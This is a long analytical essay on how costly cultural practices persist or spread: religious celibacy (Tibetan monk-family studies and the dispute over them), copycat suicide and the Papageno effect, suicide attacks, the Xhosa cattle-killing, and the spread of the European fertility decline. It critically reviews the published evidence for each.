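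In the earlier model of teachers and parents, a norm of having no children could spread only if young people gave teachers more than half the weight. But that model assumed the norm's followers were just twice as likely as others to teach. If monks were twenty times as likely, any weight above 5% would be enough. With a weight of 10%, the order would settle at about 5% of adults, who would hold about half of the teaching positions. (These numbers are invented.) A celibate order can therefore survive without much influence over each child if it holds a large share of the influential positions.

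None of this explains why anyone joins, or why parents agree to it.

### Robes, shaved heads and "brothers"

Qirko's explanation of why members stay starts with how people recognize relatives. People can't perceive shared genes directly, so they rely on cues, such as whom they grew up with, who resembles them, and whom everyone calls "brother" or "mother". An institution can reproduce these cues among strangers, and its members may then make sacrifices for one another they would normally make only for relatives. The dissertation *Induced Altruism in the Maintenance of Institutionalized Celibacy* calls this "induced altruism". Gary Johnson had already proposed the same process in soldiers.

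If this is right, celibate orders should have their members live closely together, look alike and use family terms for each other. They should also recruit the young, who form attachments more easily, and limit contact with real relatives. Qirko finds many examples. Buddhist monks traditionally shaved their heads about four times a month, and their robes were so similar that each needed a small dark mark to identify its owner. In the Dasanami, a Hindu order, disciples of the same teacher are "guru brothers", and a fellow disciple of one's teacher is an "uncle". In the sixth century, Saint Benedict had abbots read letters from monks' parents before the monks could.

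Qirko also searched descriptions of 186 societies and found institutionalized celibacy in 41 settings. In 26 of these, the celibates lived among non-relatives. Most of the 26 had the predicted practices, though the descriptions were often sketchy.

These practices have other possible uses. Identical robes prevent monks from showing off wealth, and a boy in a distant monastery can't easily run home. Armies and boarding schools also use uniforms and separate newcomers from their families, without requiring celibacy. Qirko points out that some orders insist on uniform dress even where members never meet outsiders, so the clothes aren't only for public recognition. But comparing orders would provide better evidence. If imitating a family helps to maintain celibacy, the orders that do it most thoroughly should lose the fewest members.

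Kin cues can't explain recruitment either, since they affect a boy only after he has entered the order. They do suggest that the order gains from celibacy, since a monk without children has no heirs and so has less reason to divert property from it. In Buddhist monasteries, according to Qirko, even gifts to an individual monk go to the order when he dies or leaves.

### Why a costly vow might persuade other people

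An order also needs lay people who believe its teachings and support it. In 2009 Joseph Henrich proposed that people look for evidence that a teacher believes what he teaches. Eating a mushroom, for example, is stronger evidence that someone thinks it is safe than saying so. Henrich called such acts credibility-enhancing displays. Celibacy could be one, because a priest who doubted his religion would have little reason to give up a family for it. A religion with celibate clergy might then win more converts, who would supply more recruits.

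Singh and Henrich (2020), in *Why do religious leaders observe costly prohibitions?*, tested part of this idea among the Mentawai of Siberut Island, Indonesia. They described two invented shamans to each participant. One gave up either sex with his wife or eating certain game animals, while the other merely disliked chili and liked cassava leaves. The estimated probability that participants chose the self-denying shaman was 92% when asked who believed more strongly in the religion, 88% when asked who was more cooperative, and 84% when asked who had more supernatural power. Giving up sex and giving up food had similar effects.

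The analysis excluded 28 of the 96 participants, mostly for failing checks of attention or understanding. Including everyone gave similar but weaker results. A larger limitation is that the experiment measured what people thought of the shaman's faith but not whether they came to share it, which Henrich's theory also requires. Real Mentawai shamans are also married and abstain from sex only during their training and healing ceremonies. Unlike monks, they have children whom a good reputation can help them feed, because they receive meat for healing the sick.

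How well celibacy demonstrates faith also depends on who chose it. A boy whose parents took him to a monastery at eight has not shown that he believes anything. His vow becomes better evidence of his faith once he is old enough to leave, particularly if leaving is easy. Giving up a son may make his parents seem devout, but their sacrifice is smaller if having a monk in the family leaves them with more grandchildren.

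### The family-interest account

Robert Trivers suggested in 1974 that parents might encourage a child to be celibate because this helps their other children. Micheletti and colleagues tested the idea in the Tibetan county mentioned above, where most families farm and herd yaks and sheep. They surveyed 530 households, which reported 268 living monks and only five nuns. About 15% of local males are monks, and boys typically enter monasteries at seven to ten (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality*).

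The eldest son usually inherits the household, and a later-born son is more likely to become a monk. Because monks don't inherit, a family that sends a son to the monastery can divide its property among fewer sons. Some Tibetan parents give this reason, while others cite poverty, religious merit or a boy's own interest in monks. Sometimes a lama advises that a sick son should become a monk if he recovers.

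Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were all laymen, and about as many as men who had no brothers. This suggests that the benefit came from having one fewer rival for the family's property, not from the monk's prestige or connections. Women with a monk brother had no clear advantage, which fits this explanation because sons normally inherit in this population, but the analysis included only 174 women. Men with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as other fathers, even though at least one of their sons had no children.

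Micheletti and colleagues also built a model of when natural selection would favor celibacy. To work out whose interests celibacy serves, the model treats the tendency to become a monk as genetic, without claiming that it is. If a man's becoming a monk only leaves one more woman for another man to marry, selection never favors celibacy, because the other man may be a distant relative or a stranger. Selection can favor it if monks help their own brothers in particular.

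Parents and sons then have the same conflict as in the earlier example of the daughter and the convent. If *c* is the reproduction that a monk gives up and *b* the amount that his brothers gain, his parents benefit whenever *b* is larger than *c*, but he benefits only if *b* is larger than 2*c*. (This leaves aside competition among more distant relatives in the village.)

A monk's loss, *c*, rises as monks become more common, because he gives up a better chance of marrying when there are fewer competitors. It equals 1/(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of males who are monks. The benefit *b* falls as monks become more common, because having a monk brother is less of an advantage when most other men have one too.

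To see how much parental control matters, suppose for illustration that a man's ability to compete for a wife is 1 + *k*√*z*, where *z* is the share of his brothers who are monks and *k* measures how much monks help. If *k* is 0.5, parents' interests favor making 4.6% of boys monks, while the boys' own interests favor only 1.4%. For monks to reach 15% of males, *k* would have to be about 1.4 if parents decided and about 6.2 if boys did. In Micheletti and colleagues' model, selection can favor celibacy even when boys decide, although monks are then much rarer. Their abstract, however, says that selection can favor celibacy "only" when parents decide.

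### Do monks' families really have more descendants?

von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, objected that a benefit to the brothers isn't enough. Suppose that a family has two sons who would each have had one child. If one becomes a monk and the other has 1.75 children, the parents have 1.75 grandchildren instead of two. With *n* sons, making one a monk pays off only if each of the others has more than *n*/(*n* − 1) times as many children as before. The threshold is 2 for two sons and 1.5 for three. The parents of three sons could therefore gain, but von Pein and colleagues argue that such families were a minority, because the government limits couples in this population to three children.

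That last point is weaker than it looks, because the limit dates from the late 1980s. The men in this analysis were born between 1961 and 2000, so it can't have affected the older men's parents. Still, in the data, 646 of the 934 men have no brother, so families with three sons were probably uncommon anyway.

Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023) replied in *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* that, among laymen with a brother, firstborns had 1.08 children on average and younger brothers only 0.45. A family that makes the younger son a monk therefore gives up fewer grandchildren than the objection assumes. On these figures, the elder brother needs only 1.42 times as many children for his parents to have as many grandchildren as they would if both sons were laymen. In a new analysis of 134 firstborn men with exactly one younger brother, those whose brother was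 a monk had 1.59 times as many children as the others.

From these numbers, the elder brother appears to gain about 0.64 children while the monk gives up 0.45, a net gain of 0.19 grandchildren for their parents. Weighted by relatedness, however, the monk loses 0.23 (0.45 × ½) and gains only 0.16 (0.64 × ¼). The model predicts this pattern when parents make the decision.

The calculation is uncertain, though. The 95% confidence interval around 1.59 runs from 1.12 to 2.27, so the true figure could easily be below the break-even point. Younger brothers may also have had few children partly because they were young, as some of the men surveyed were only about 17. If younger brothers have more children later, the threshold will rise toward 2.

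von Pein and colleagues also criticized the choice of fathers for comparison. Since firstborns rarely become monks, a man with one son is unlikely to have a monk son, and a man with only daughters can't have one. Yet the original comparison included both. In *Correction to 'Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits'*, Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023) made this clearer by changing the description of the comparison group from men "with only lay sons" to men "without monk sons". Of the 1,195 men with at least one son, only 236 had two or more.

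von Pein and colleagues asked for an analysis of those 236 men, and the reply provides it. Fathers of monks had about 1.14 times as many grandchildren as the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 14% fewer grandchildren to 51% more. The estimate is close to the original one, so the wider comparison group doesn't seem to have produced the whole effect. But the best comparison can't tell us whether sending a son to the monastery raised or lowered the number of grandchildren.

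Micheletti and colleagues answer that their model doesn't require fathers of monks to have more grandchildren. Once the practice has reached the level that suits parents best, another monk should not change the number of grandchildren. This is correct, but it makes the account hard to test by counting grandchildren, since either a gain or no difference would support it. Only a clear loss would count against it, and 236 fathers are too few to rule one out.

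von Pein and colleagues asked for the full dataset and didn't receive it. Micheletti and colleagues explain that they had promised anonymity, and that releasing every requested variable would make 43% of the grandfathers uniquely identifiable. That is a good reason, but it means only the researchers whose work is in dispute can analyze the full dataset. von Pein and colleagues also found impossible figures in the supplementary tables, such as an overall average age at first birth that was lower than the average for each of the two groups it combined. The correction replaced those ages.

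Families who sent a son to a monastery may already have differed from those who did not. The survey recorded wealth in 2017, often decades after the decision. Micheletti and colleagues note that the government had divided livestock according to household size in the early 1980s, so early differences in wealth were probably modest, but the families could have differed in other ways.

A further objection is that cultural practices don't spread the way genes do, so a genetic model can't explain why parents adopted this one. Micheletti and colleagues reply that parents can accept or reject a practice according to how well it works for them. This reply is more plausible for celibacy than it was for small families, because parents can see whether a son has enough yaks to marry but can't easily foresee how many grandchildren they will have.

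### Do monks' relatives live longer?

A family with fewer heirs may also have more to spend on its older members. Zhou and colleagues followed 713 people aged 50 and over in the same part of Gansu for about seven years. After they controlled for age, sex, wealth and other factors, people with a monk in the household died at 31% of the rate of people without one.

The estimate depends on only 54 deaths, 11 of them in monks' households. The 713 people also seem to include 47 monks, although Zhou and colleagues didn't record whether monks died. If the monks were included, the death rate for their households is too low. Leaving them out would raise it from 4.2% to about 5.1%, still well below the 9.5% in other households.

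More seriously, Zhou and colleagues had no information about people's health at the start. A couple in poor health may have needed all their sons at home, so healthier parents might have been more likely to send one away. The apparent 69% reduction in deaths is also far larger than the 13% reduction they cite from a study of religious activity among Chinese people aged 80 and over. The result is compatible with the family-interest account but adds little to it. Most people over 50 can raise their inclusive fitness only by helping relatives, for instance by looking after grandchildren, and the study didn't measure whether they did.

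### A comparison of 352 societies

If parents use celibacy to reduce competition among their children, it should be more common where that competition is intense. *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* (Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace, 2026) tests this prediction using descriptions of 352 societies, 51 of which had some form of lifelong religious celibacy. Šaffa and colleagues expected to find monks where a groom's family pays for a marriage, because brothers then compete for the money, and nuns where a bride's family pays.

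The table gives the main estimates. A positive number means the condition makes celibacy more likely, and an estimate of 0.7 would mean it roughly doubles the odds. The estimates for monks and nuns come from only 44 of the celibate societies.

| Condition | Outcome | Estimate | 90% interval | Probability that the effect is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less polygyny | Any celibacy | 1.23 | 0.59 to 1.84 | over 99% |
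| Heritable land | Any celibacy | 0.45 | −0.16 to 1.08 | 89% |
| Large marriage payments | Any celibacy | 0.15 | −0.42 to 0.72 | 67% |
| Groom's family pays | Monks | 0.62 | −0.07 to 1.34 | 93% |
| Inheritance through the male line | Monks | 0.61 | −0.17 to 1.35 | 90% |
| Polygyny | Monks | 0.29 | −0.39 to 0.97 | 76% |
| Monogamy or polyandry | Nuns | 0.49 | −0.22 to 1.19 | 88% |
| Bride's family pays | Nuns | 0.30 | −0.39 to 1.01 | 76% |

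All eight estimates are in the predicted direction, but only the one for less polygyny is clearly different from zero. The estimates also come from overlapping sets of societies, so they are not independent. Šaffa and colleagues report much stronger statistical significance for some differences between simulated societies, but those tests add no evidence because researchers can increase the significance by simulating more societies.

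The clearest result, the link between monogamy and religious celibacy, may exist because Christian missionaries promoted monogamy and also brought celibate clergy. The statistical models account for differences between religions, but within Christian or Buddhist societies the link was weak and uncertain. Religion also explained about twice as much of the variation in whether societies had celibacy as shared ancestry did, which Šaffa and colleagues measured by similarity of language.

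Šaffa and colleagues did not measure competition among siblings directly, and they treated celibacy as absent if the descriptions didn't mention it. Some societies also don't fit their account. Hindu families in the higher castes paid large dowries but had no tradition of sending daughters to convents, and many African societies have large marriage payments but no monks. Šaffa and colleagues suggest that high dowries in India may be too recent, or that some parents there killed infant daughters instead. They also suggest that Africa had enough land to make inheritance less of a problem. These suggestions are plausible, but each explains an exception after the fact.

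The comparison therefore offers only modest support for the family-interest account. It also isn't an independent check, because Ruth Mace is an author of this study and of both the Tibetan fertility and mortality studies.

### Which of these accounts can be true together?

These explanations could all apply to the same boy. His parents might send him to a monastery so that his brother can keep the herd together. He might then stay because the monastery gives him new "brothers", and villagers impressed by his sacrifice might raise their own children to respect monks. Recruitment explains how the order survives, the family's interests explain why parents supply recruits, kin cues explain why monks stay, and credibility explains why lay people support them.

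The accounts conflict over what the family gains. Qirko writes that a Buddhist monk's relatives typically gain religious merit but few material benefits, and often spend more on his clothing, ordination and ritual meals than they save by not feeding him. On that evidence, the order benefits at the family's expense. But monks in Burma gave up their right to inherit, which would have left more for their brothers, and Qirko doesn't count this as a benefit to the family. The accounts also differ on contact with relatives. Kin-cue theory predicts that orders will discourage it, but Zhou and colleagues report that Tibetan monks keep up ties with their households and may go home periodically.

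To find out whether families gain from sending a son to a monastery, researchers would need to follow them from before he enters until all his siblings have finished having children. They would also need to record the parents' early wealth, the number and birth order of their sons, and who made the decision, and then compare parents with the same number of sons. Families that sent a sick boy on a lama's advice would be particularly useful to study, because a son can fall ill whether or not his parents have a herd to divide. These families should therefore differ less from their neighbors than families that sent a son to protect an inheritance.

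The decline of monastic life could also help distinguish between the accounts. In Thailand, it followed the spread of compulsory schooling and new jobs in the 1960s. Šaffa and colleagues think monastic life declined because sons depended less on their parents' property, but schools also gave boys other teachers to admire, which may have weakened the monks' influence. If property was the reason, recruitment should have fallen most among landowning families with several sons, whereas a loss of influence should also have reduced it among only sons and the landless. The credibility account predicts that lay people would find married clergy less convincing, which could be tested in religions that dropped celibacy, such as Protestant Christianity and Japanese Zen Buddhism.

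Celibacy is thus a less clear example of long-lasting maladaptive culture than it first appears. It probably lowers the Tibetan monks' inclusive fitness, but it may not lower their parents', and a boy who entered a monastery at eight didn't choose it by imitating someone he admired. Adults who choose to become priests or nuns would be a better test of whether people learn behavior from others that lowers their own fitness. The evidence about their families is mixed. Micheletti and colleagues cite studies in which the families of nineteenth-century Irish priests were larger and richer than others, while those of Catholic priests in the United States today tend to be larger but poorer. Neither study showed whether the priests' brothers and sisters had more children as a result.

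## Can suicide and martyrdom spread by imitation?

Someone who dies young can't spend decades teaching other people's children, as a celibate monk can, so if suicide or martyrdom spreads by imitation, the living have to pass on the example. Journalists may do this when they report a celebrity's suicide, as may organizations that want volunteers for suicide attacks. In the Xhosa cattle-killing of 1856–57 in southern Africa, many people destroyed their own food because they believed a prophecy that they would prosper as a result. These events have little in common beyond the loss of life, and each needs its own explanation.

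### Do suicides rise after news reports?

After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people said readers were imitating its hero's suicide, and some authorities banned the book. The sociologist Émile Durkheim later argued that imitation affects only a few people close to the person who died, and merely hastens deaths that would have happened anyway. Phillips (1974) disagreed in *The influence of suggestion on suicide*, and named the rise in suicides after a publicized one the "Werther effect".

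Phillips collected suicides reported on the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1967. For each, he compared the month's national total with the average for the same month in the years before and after. In November 1965, for example, the United States had 1,710 suicides, compared with an expected 1,652. The total was higher than expected in 26 of 33 comparisons, and there were about 58 extra deaths per story. The rise was larger when a story stayed longer on the front page of a popular New York newspaper. In Britain, suicides rose after two stories that made the front page of the *Daily Mirror*, but not after American stories that it ignored.

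Phillips found no rise in suicides in the month before a suicide story appeared, as would be expected if worsening social conditions had caused both the reported suicide and those that followed. Mesoudi (2009), in *The Cultural Dynamics of Copycat Suicide*, reports that researchers have not found a compensating fall in suicides later, which would be expected if, as Durkheim thought, imitation only hastened deaths that would have happened anyway.

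Grief is harder to rule out. Phillips argued that most of the people in the front-page stories he studied were too obscure for the whole country to mourn. Later research extended his series to 1977 and found a significant rise in suicides only after celebrities' suicides. This fits prestige bias, but it also weakens his argument, because strangers do mourn celebrities. Phillips also found no significant rise after the deaths of eight US presidents, but eight deaths are too few to settle the matter.

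*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of the better studies. Suicides rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%) after reports of a celebrity's suicide, typically over about a month. The rise was 17% in studies of entertainers and 8% in studies of other celebrities. For suicide reporting in general, each additional article made almost no difference. But that result came from only five studies, most of which measured suicides only over the next day or so, and the articles included both harmful and helpful ones.

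The 13% may be too high. Results varied greatly between studies, and small or negative results seemed to be missing, perhaps because researchers hadn't published them. Three of the 14 celebrity studies were about the actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, and the estimate fell to 10% when only one of the three was included. The studies compared periods before and after a report, so they couldn't directly test whether the report caused the rise. Still, *Suicide and the news and information media* (Pirkis, 2018) finds the association in the vast majority of 56 newspaper studies, with larger rises after heavier coverage. That pattern is hard to explain if the reports have no effect.

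In *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*, Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate separately how past suicides influence people who already have suicidal thoughts and people who don't. They fitted a model to US suicide deaths and calls to the 988 Lifeline, a crisis line. After Robin Williams's death, the estimated influence on people already having suicidal thoughts tripled. The influence on people without such thoughts rose more than a thousandfold, from a very low level. Both returned to normal within about two weeks, although the number of people with suicidal thoughts stayed high for longer.

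These estimates suggest that publicity also affects people who were not already at risk. But Shaman and colleagues held the model's other rates fixed, so a sudden rise in deaths could appear in it only as contagion. Calls may also have increased because news reports gave the helpline's number. The effect isn't universal, since Shaman and colleagues cite research that found no significant rise in suicides in England and Wales after the same death.

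### How prestige and mass media produce clusters

Mesoudi simulated 1,000 people in 100 groups of ten to see what patterns imitation would produce. In each time step, each person had a small chance of dying by suicide, depending on their own risk factors. A death raised the risk for others in the group during the next step. When this influence was strong, the simulation usually produced brief clusters of deaths in particular groups, like those researchers have reported in schools and hospitals.

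Similar clusters can form without imitation if people at high risk end up together, as they do in a psychiatric hospital. In the simulation, such groups tended to have high death rates throughout, whereas imitation tended to produce short bursts. This difference is useful but not decisive, because short bursts also appeared in every run without imitation when people within each group had identical risk factors and the groups differed greatly.

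Mesoudi represented mass media by letting a death influence people in every group. If each death doubled everyone's risk, the number of deaths grew out of control, which doesn't happen in real populations. With a baseline risk of 0.5%, doubling the risk for the other 999 people leads to about five more deaths, each of which leads to about five more.

The result changes if only celebrities' deaths have any influence and 1% of people are celebrities. If a celebrity's death makes everyone else's risk six times as high, about 25 more people die, but on average only 0.25 of them are celebrities, so the wave usually ends there. In the simulation, combining mass media with prestige bias produced brief, population-wide clusters in all ten runs. Mass media spread the influence to everyone, and prestige bias kept the wave short because most deaths influenced no one.

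The simulation's baseline risk was far from realistic, at least 0.1% per step compared with a US suicide rate of about 0.011% a year. The simulation also replaced everyone who died with a new person and didn't let children inherit a tendency to imitate, so it can't show whether natural selection would reduce that tendency.

Mesoudi, following Henrich and McElreath, regards imitative suicide as a by-product of learning rules that usually help people. This is plausible because such suicides are rare. At the US rate above, a 13% rise for one month means about one extra death per 840,000 people. Selection against copying these deaths would be extremely weak, while a general reluctance to learn from admired people could affect almost everyone. For someone who would have had two children, the loss of fitness is still enormous, and there is no sign that relatives gain. Phillips cites research showing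 that bereaved people are themselves at higher risk of suicide. This example shows that a useful way of learning can occasionally have a terrible result, but not that culture has greatly lowered a population's fitness.

### Stories of coping can protect people

People can also learn from someone who survives a crisis. In Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, Papageno plans to end his life until others persuade him not to, and researchers call the protective influence of such stories the Papageno effect. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* reports that the first study of this effect found that suicides fell after news reports about people who considered suicide but got through the crisis. *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality* cites a meta-analysis in which stories of hope and recovery especially helped people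 vulnerable to suicidal thoughts or behavior.

Researchers have tested such stories in randomized trials, which they could not ethically do with reports likely to cause harm. The trials give better evidence of cause and effect than comparisons before and after a news story, but they measured suicidal thoughts, not deaths. If stories can reduce those thoughts, it is more plausible that other stories can increase them.

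Many countries have guidelines for reporting suicide without sensationalism and with information about help. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, found that reporting improved in several respects after such guidelines were released. Only three of the studies they reviewed measured deaths, too few for a firm conclusion about whether the guidelines reduce suicides. More studies of deaths would help test imitation, because if coverage causes the rise in suicides, better coverage should reduce it.

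### Who carries out suicide attacks, and why?

Attackers who expect to become martyrs are not simply another example of imitative suicide. *Altruism in Suicide Terror Organizations* (Qirko, 2009) reviews research suggesting that these attackers are no more likely than others in their population to be mentally ill, poor or badly educated. Some are better educated than average. Recruiters typically turn away volunteers who seem suicidal. The attackers' ordinary mental health may therefore partly result from this screening, and research on attackers can't show who volunteered.

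Up to 2009, when Qirko's evidence ends, organizations were behind almost all suicide attacks. They chose the target, trained the attacker and supplied what was needed. Secular groups carried out about half of the attacks in the three decades before 2003, so no single religion explains them. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, one of the most active groups, had a Marxist-Leninist ideology.

People learn to admire martyrdom. In southern Lebanon, communities celebrated past attackers, and what relatives, friends and religious leaders said about them influenced new volunteers. Qirko objects that millions of people see such praise and very few become attackers. Praise alone is therefore not enough, but it could still matter, because an organization may need only a few attackers and turn other volunteers away. Better evidence against the importance of praise comes from Chechnya, where families and neighbors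 often opposed the groups behind the attacks, and from Iraq, where many attackers came from outside the local community.

Benefits to relatives might explain some attacks. Estimates of payments from Hezbollah, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to attackers' families range from $300 to $15,000, and the families may also gain status. But if an attacker gives up having two children, his siblings would need to raise four extra children to make up for the genetic loss. Qirko reports no count of nieces and nephews, and the smaller payments seem unlikely to have such an effect. Chechen and Tamil groups typically offered no such rewards.

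Researchers who emphasize family benefits also disagree about who is most likely to volunteer. The economist Jean-Paul Azam compares an attack to an extreme form of saving for one's descendants, and suggests that wealth and education make people more willing to do it. David Goetze and Patrick James instead point to young, unmarried men with poor prospects, who have less to lose. The attackers' varied backgrounds don't clearly support either prediction. Revenge is another possible motive, because many potential recruits had lost relatives or seen them injured or jailed. But even sincere revenge may not benefit the surviving family, particularly if the enemy retaliates.

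Some attackers expect a reward in the afterlife. Qirko cites one man who wrote of paradise both in a public statement and in a letter meant only for his family, which suggests that he believed in it. This belief could make dying in an attack seem worthwhile to the attacker even if his relatives gained nothing. But most people who believe in such rewards never volunteer, so researchers still have to explain what distinguishes those who do.

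Commitment to a small group may help explain suicide attacks. Soldiers often risk their lives more for the few people beside them than for a country or cause. The psychologist Ariel Merari describes a similar commitment among attackers, who promise one another "I will if you will" and find it hard to back out once others have made the promise. Qirko adds his earlier idea that an organization can strengthen loyalty by making strangers seem like family. He finds many of the practices he predicts in these groups, but a secret organization has other reasons to keep recruits in small cells and away from home.

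The organization's gain is easier to identify than the family's. Its leaders choose suicide attacks as one of several ways to pursue their goals. Because they don't carry out the attacks themselves, they survive to recruit and train the next volunteer, so a new attacker doesn't have to imitate the last one directly. This resembles Cronk's suggestion that people use culture to manipulate one another. The attacker probably suffers a large loss of inclusive fitness, while the people who encouraged him may lose nothing.

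### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In April 1856, a Xhosa girl of about 15 named Nongqawuse said she had met the spirits of her ancestors near the Gxarha River, in what is now South Africa's Eastern Cape. She said they had told her that the Xhosa must kill their cattle and stop growing crops. In return, the dead would rise, the settlers would be swept into the sea, and the people would receive healthy cattle and full grain stores. Her uncle Mhlakaza, a diviner, doubted her until she described a man he recognized as his dead brother. He took the prophecy to King Sarili, and the cattle-killing spread well beyond the king's own branch of the Xhosa.

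European settlers were already taking the Xhosa's land, a war with the British had ended only three years before, and an epidemic of lung disease was killing their cattle. A family whose herd was dying may not have seen killing the animals early as a great sacrifice. Destroying crops was much harder to justify unless the prophecy was true.

A minority refused to take part. When the promised events failed to happen, believers blamed these *amagogotya*, or "stingy ones". This let them keep their faith in the prophecy and gave them a reason to press their neighbors to kill more cattle. Nongqawuse predicted that the new world would arrive on 18 February 1857. After that day passed, Sarili announced that it would come in another eight days, and the killing reached its peak.

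By early 1858 the movement was over. People had killed more than 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people had starved. The population of British Kaffraria, a neighboring British territory, fell from 105,000 to fewer than 27,000. This drop of at least 78,000 is well above the estimated number of deaths, so many people must have left in search of food and work.

Historians disagree about how much of this was due to belief and how much to colonial pressure. Some point out that the prophecy made sense to people who already honored their ancestors, had heard Christian teaching about resurrection, and suspected that their cattle were contaminated. Others emphasize conquest and the loss of land, without which far fewer people might have listened to a promise that the settlers would disappear. Some colonial officials claimed that Xhosa chiefs had planned the famine to drive their people to war, while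 many Xhosa have held that the British tricked Nongqawuse. The colony gained land and laborers from the disaster, but that isn't evidence that its officials started it.

Shared hardship and social learning are compatible explanations for why Xhosa believers destroyed their grain. Hardship alone wouldn't lead people to do this on a prophet's advice, so they had to learn that response from others. The people who refused are a useful comparison because they lived through the same conquest and epidemic. If believers had mostly lost more cattle to disease, their circumstances would explain much of the difference. Whom people trusted probably mattered more if neighbors with equally healthy herds made different choices.

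The cattle-killing caused an immense loss of genetic fitness, and relatives could hardly make up for it when whole families were starving together. But the believers gave up their food because they expected to get back more than they had lost, not because they valued death or poverty. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a false belief can spread quickly and do great harm, but much weaker evidence that people can come to want what harms them.

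### How can a norm outlast the people it kills?

A norm of martyrdom can last because most people who approve of it don't die for it. An organization recruits only a few of them to act. In an invented example, 100,000 young people admire martyrs, and ten of them die in attacks each year for ten years. If everyone in the group would otherwise have had two children, the deaths reduce the group's births by only 0.1%. The survivors can teach their children to admire martyrs, much as married Buddhists teach theirs to respect monks.

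The Xhosa prophecy could not last in this way because it required almost everyone to make the sacrifice. It also promised results on a particular day, and people could see that they had not come. Nobody alive can check whether a martyr has reached paradise, so the next volunteer isn't discouraged even if the promise is false.

Imitative suicide can spread without an organization or an approving community. Millions of people can learn of one death from a news report, although the report will never put most of them at risk. Because reports of other deaths can follow years later, the behavior can recur even if each wave of imitation ends within weeks.

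Audiences and organizations may not be equally important to martyrdom. Researchers could compare their importance by studying places where an organization gave up suicide attacks but the public still honored past attackers. If the attacks stopped, public admiration alone was not enough to sustain them. If individuals kept attacking without an organization's help, public admiration would matter more than the evidence up to 2009 suggests.

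## Is low-fitness behavior learned from others or triggered by circumstances?

The Xhosa believers acted on a prophecy, but couples might have fewer children simply because their circumstances make it seem sensible. If those circumstances changed across a continent, birth rates could fall throughout it without couples copying each other.

In 1992 the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides distinguished evoked culture, in which groups differ because the same evolved psychology responds to different circumstances, from transmitted culture, in which groups differ because people learned different things from others. In their jukebox analogy, as Boyd and Richerson describe it, every jukebox in the world holds the same records and has a program that picks one according to local conditions. All the jukeboxes in Brazil play one tune and all those in England play another. A visitor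 could mistake this for a difference in musical traditions, even though no jukebox copied its tune from another. Tooby and Cosmides accept that people learn from each other, but they think anthropologists and historians overestimate how many group differences come from such learning.

Behavior triggered by circumstances, called evoked behavior, can still lower genetic fitness. A psychological program that evolved under old conditions may produce the wrong behavior under new ones, which is called mismatch. Both sides can therefore agree that a behavior lowers fitness but disagree about whether people learned it from others or circumstances triggered it.

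### How births could fall without a new norm

Lower child mortality is one possible trigger for having fewer children. Colleran describes models in which people have extra children when they are unsure how many will survive, and fewer when they can be confident. Suppose that every couple wants at least a 90% chance of raising two children. They need seven births if half of all children die young, but only three if one in ten does. In this example, births fall without any change in what couples want. School fees and competition for good jobs could reduce births further.

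Boyd and Richerson's best argument for transmitted culture doesn't help much here. Nobody can invent a kayak alone, so circumstances alone can't explain why people build them. But Boyd and Richerson accept that one person may invent something simple, such as a new knot, and stopping at two children is simple too. The French couples who first limited their families didn't even need new technology. They relied on methods such as withdrawal, which people had known since biblical times, according to Spolaore and Wacziarg (2021), in *Fertility and Modernity*.

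### What each account predicts

If family size is a response to circumstances, neighbors in the same circumstances should have families of similar size, even if their ancestors spoke different languages and belonged to different churches. If it is learned from others, the neighbors' family sizes may differ for as long as they learn from different people.

The accounts also make different predictions about people who move. If circumstances trigger the behavior, a woman who moves from Brazil to England should start behaving like English women as soon as she arrives. If she learned her norms at home, she should bring them with her and change them only as she learns from her new neighbors. Both accounts allow migrants to come to resemble the locals, so finding that they do doesn't help decide between them. Finding that migrants keep some of their old habits is more informative, though childhood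 circumstances might also have lasting effects on what a person wants. Migrants' daughters are a better test because they grow up in the new country.

### Neighbors who speak different languages

The border between French-speaking Wallonia and Dutch-speaking Flanders provides something close to a natural experiment. The demographer Ron Lesthaeghe matched 70 Walloon villages with neighboring Flemish villages that had similar economic conditions. Fertility fell first in the Walloon village in 62 of the 70 pairs, when chance alone would give about 35. On average, fertility began to fall 20 years earlier in the Walloon villages. The villagers lived close to each other but seldom married across the language border.

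Spolaore and Wacziarg report this study and give similar examples from larger places. The fertility figures in the table are births to married women as a share of the number they would have had at the birth rates of the Hutterites, a religious group that doesn't limit births.

| Place and regional language | Literacy in 1880 | Start of fertility decline | Marital fertility, 1881–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|
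| Liège (French) | 59% | 1875 | 0.50 |
| Bruges (Dutch) | 61% | 1905 | 0.80 |
| Barcelona (Catalan, close to French) | 43% | 1865 | 0.46 |
| Bilbao (Basque, unrelated to French) | 46% | 1925 | 0.71 |

Literacy is only one circumstance among many, so the matched villages are much better evidence than the cities. But a defender of evoked culture could reply that language is also a circumstance. If a French-speaking child could get a better job than a Dutch-speaking child with the same schooling, Walloon parents had more reason to have few children and educate them well. To test this, researchers would need to know how much schooling raised earnings on each side of the border.

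### The spread of small families from France

Spolaore and Wacziarg looked for the same pattern across 771 regions in 25 European countries. They dated the start of each region's fertility decline to the first 10% fall in marital fertility, which came in 1899 on average. They measured a region's cultural distance from France by counting the branches leading to French on the family tree of languages that the region's traditional language doesn't share. Italian shares four of the ten branches, so its distance is six.

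Within the same country, each extra step in distance from French delayed the decline by about 2.2 years. A region at the maximum distance of ten steps would start about 22 years after one that spoke the French of Paris. When Spolaore and Wacziarg controlled for literacy, urbanization, population density and distance from coalfields, the delay was 3.9 years per step, although only 296 regions had all the data. With these controls, distance from English, the language of the first industrial country, made no difference.

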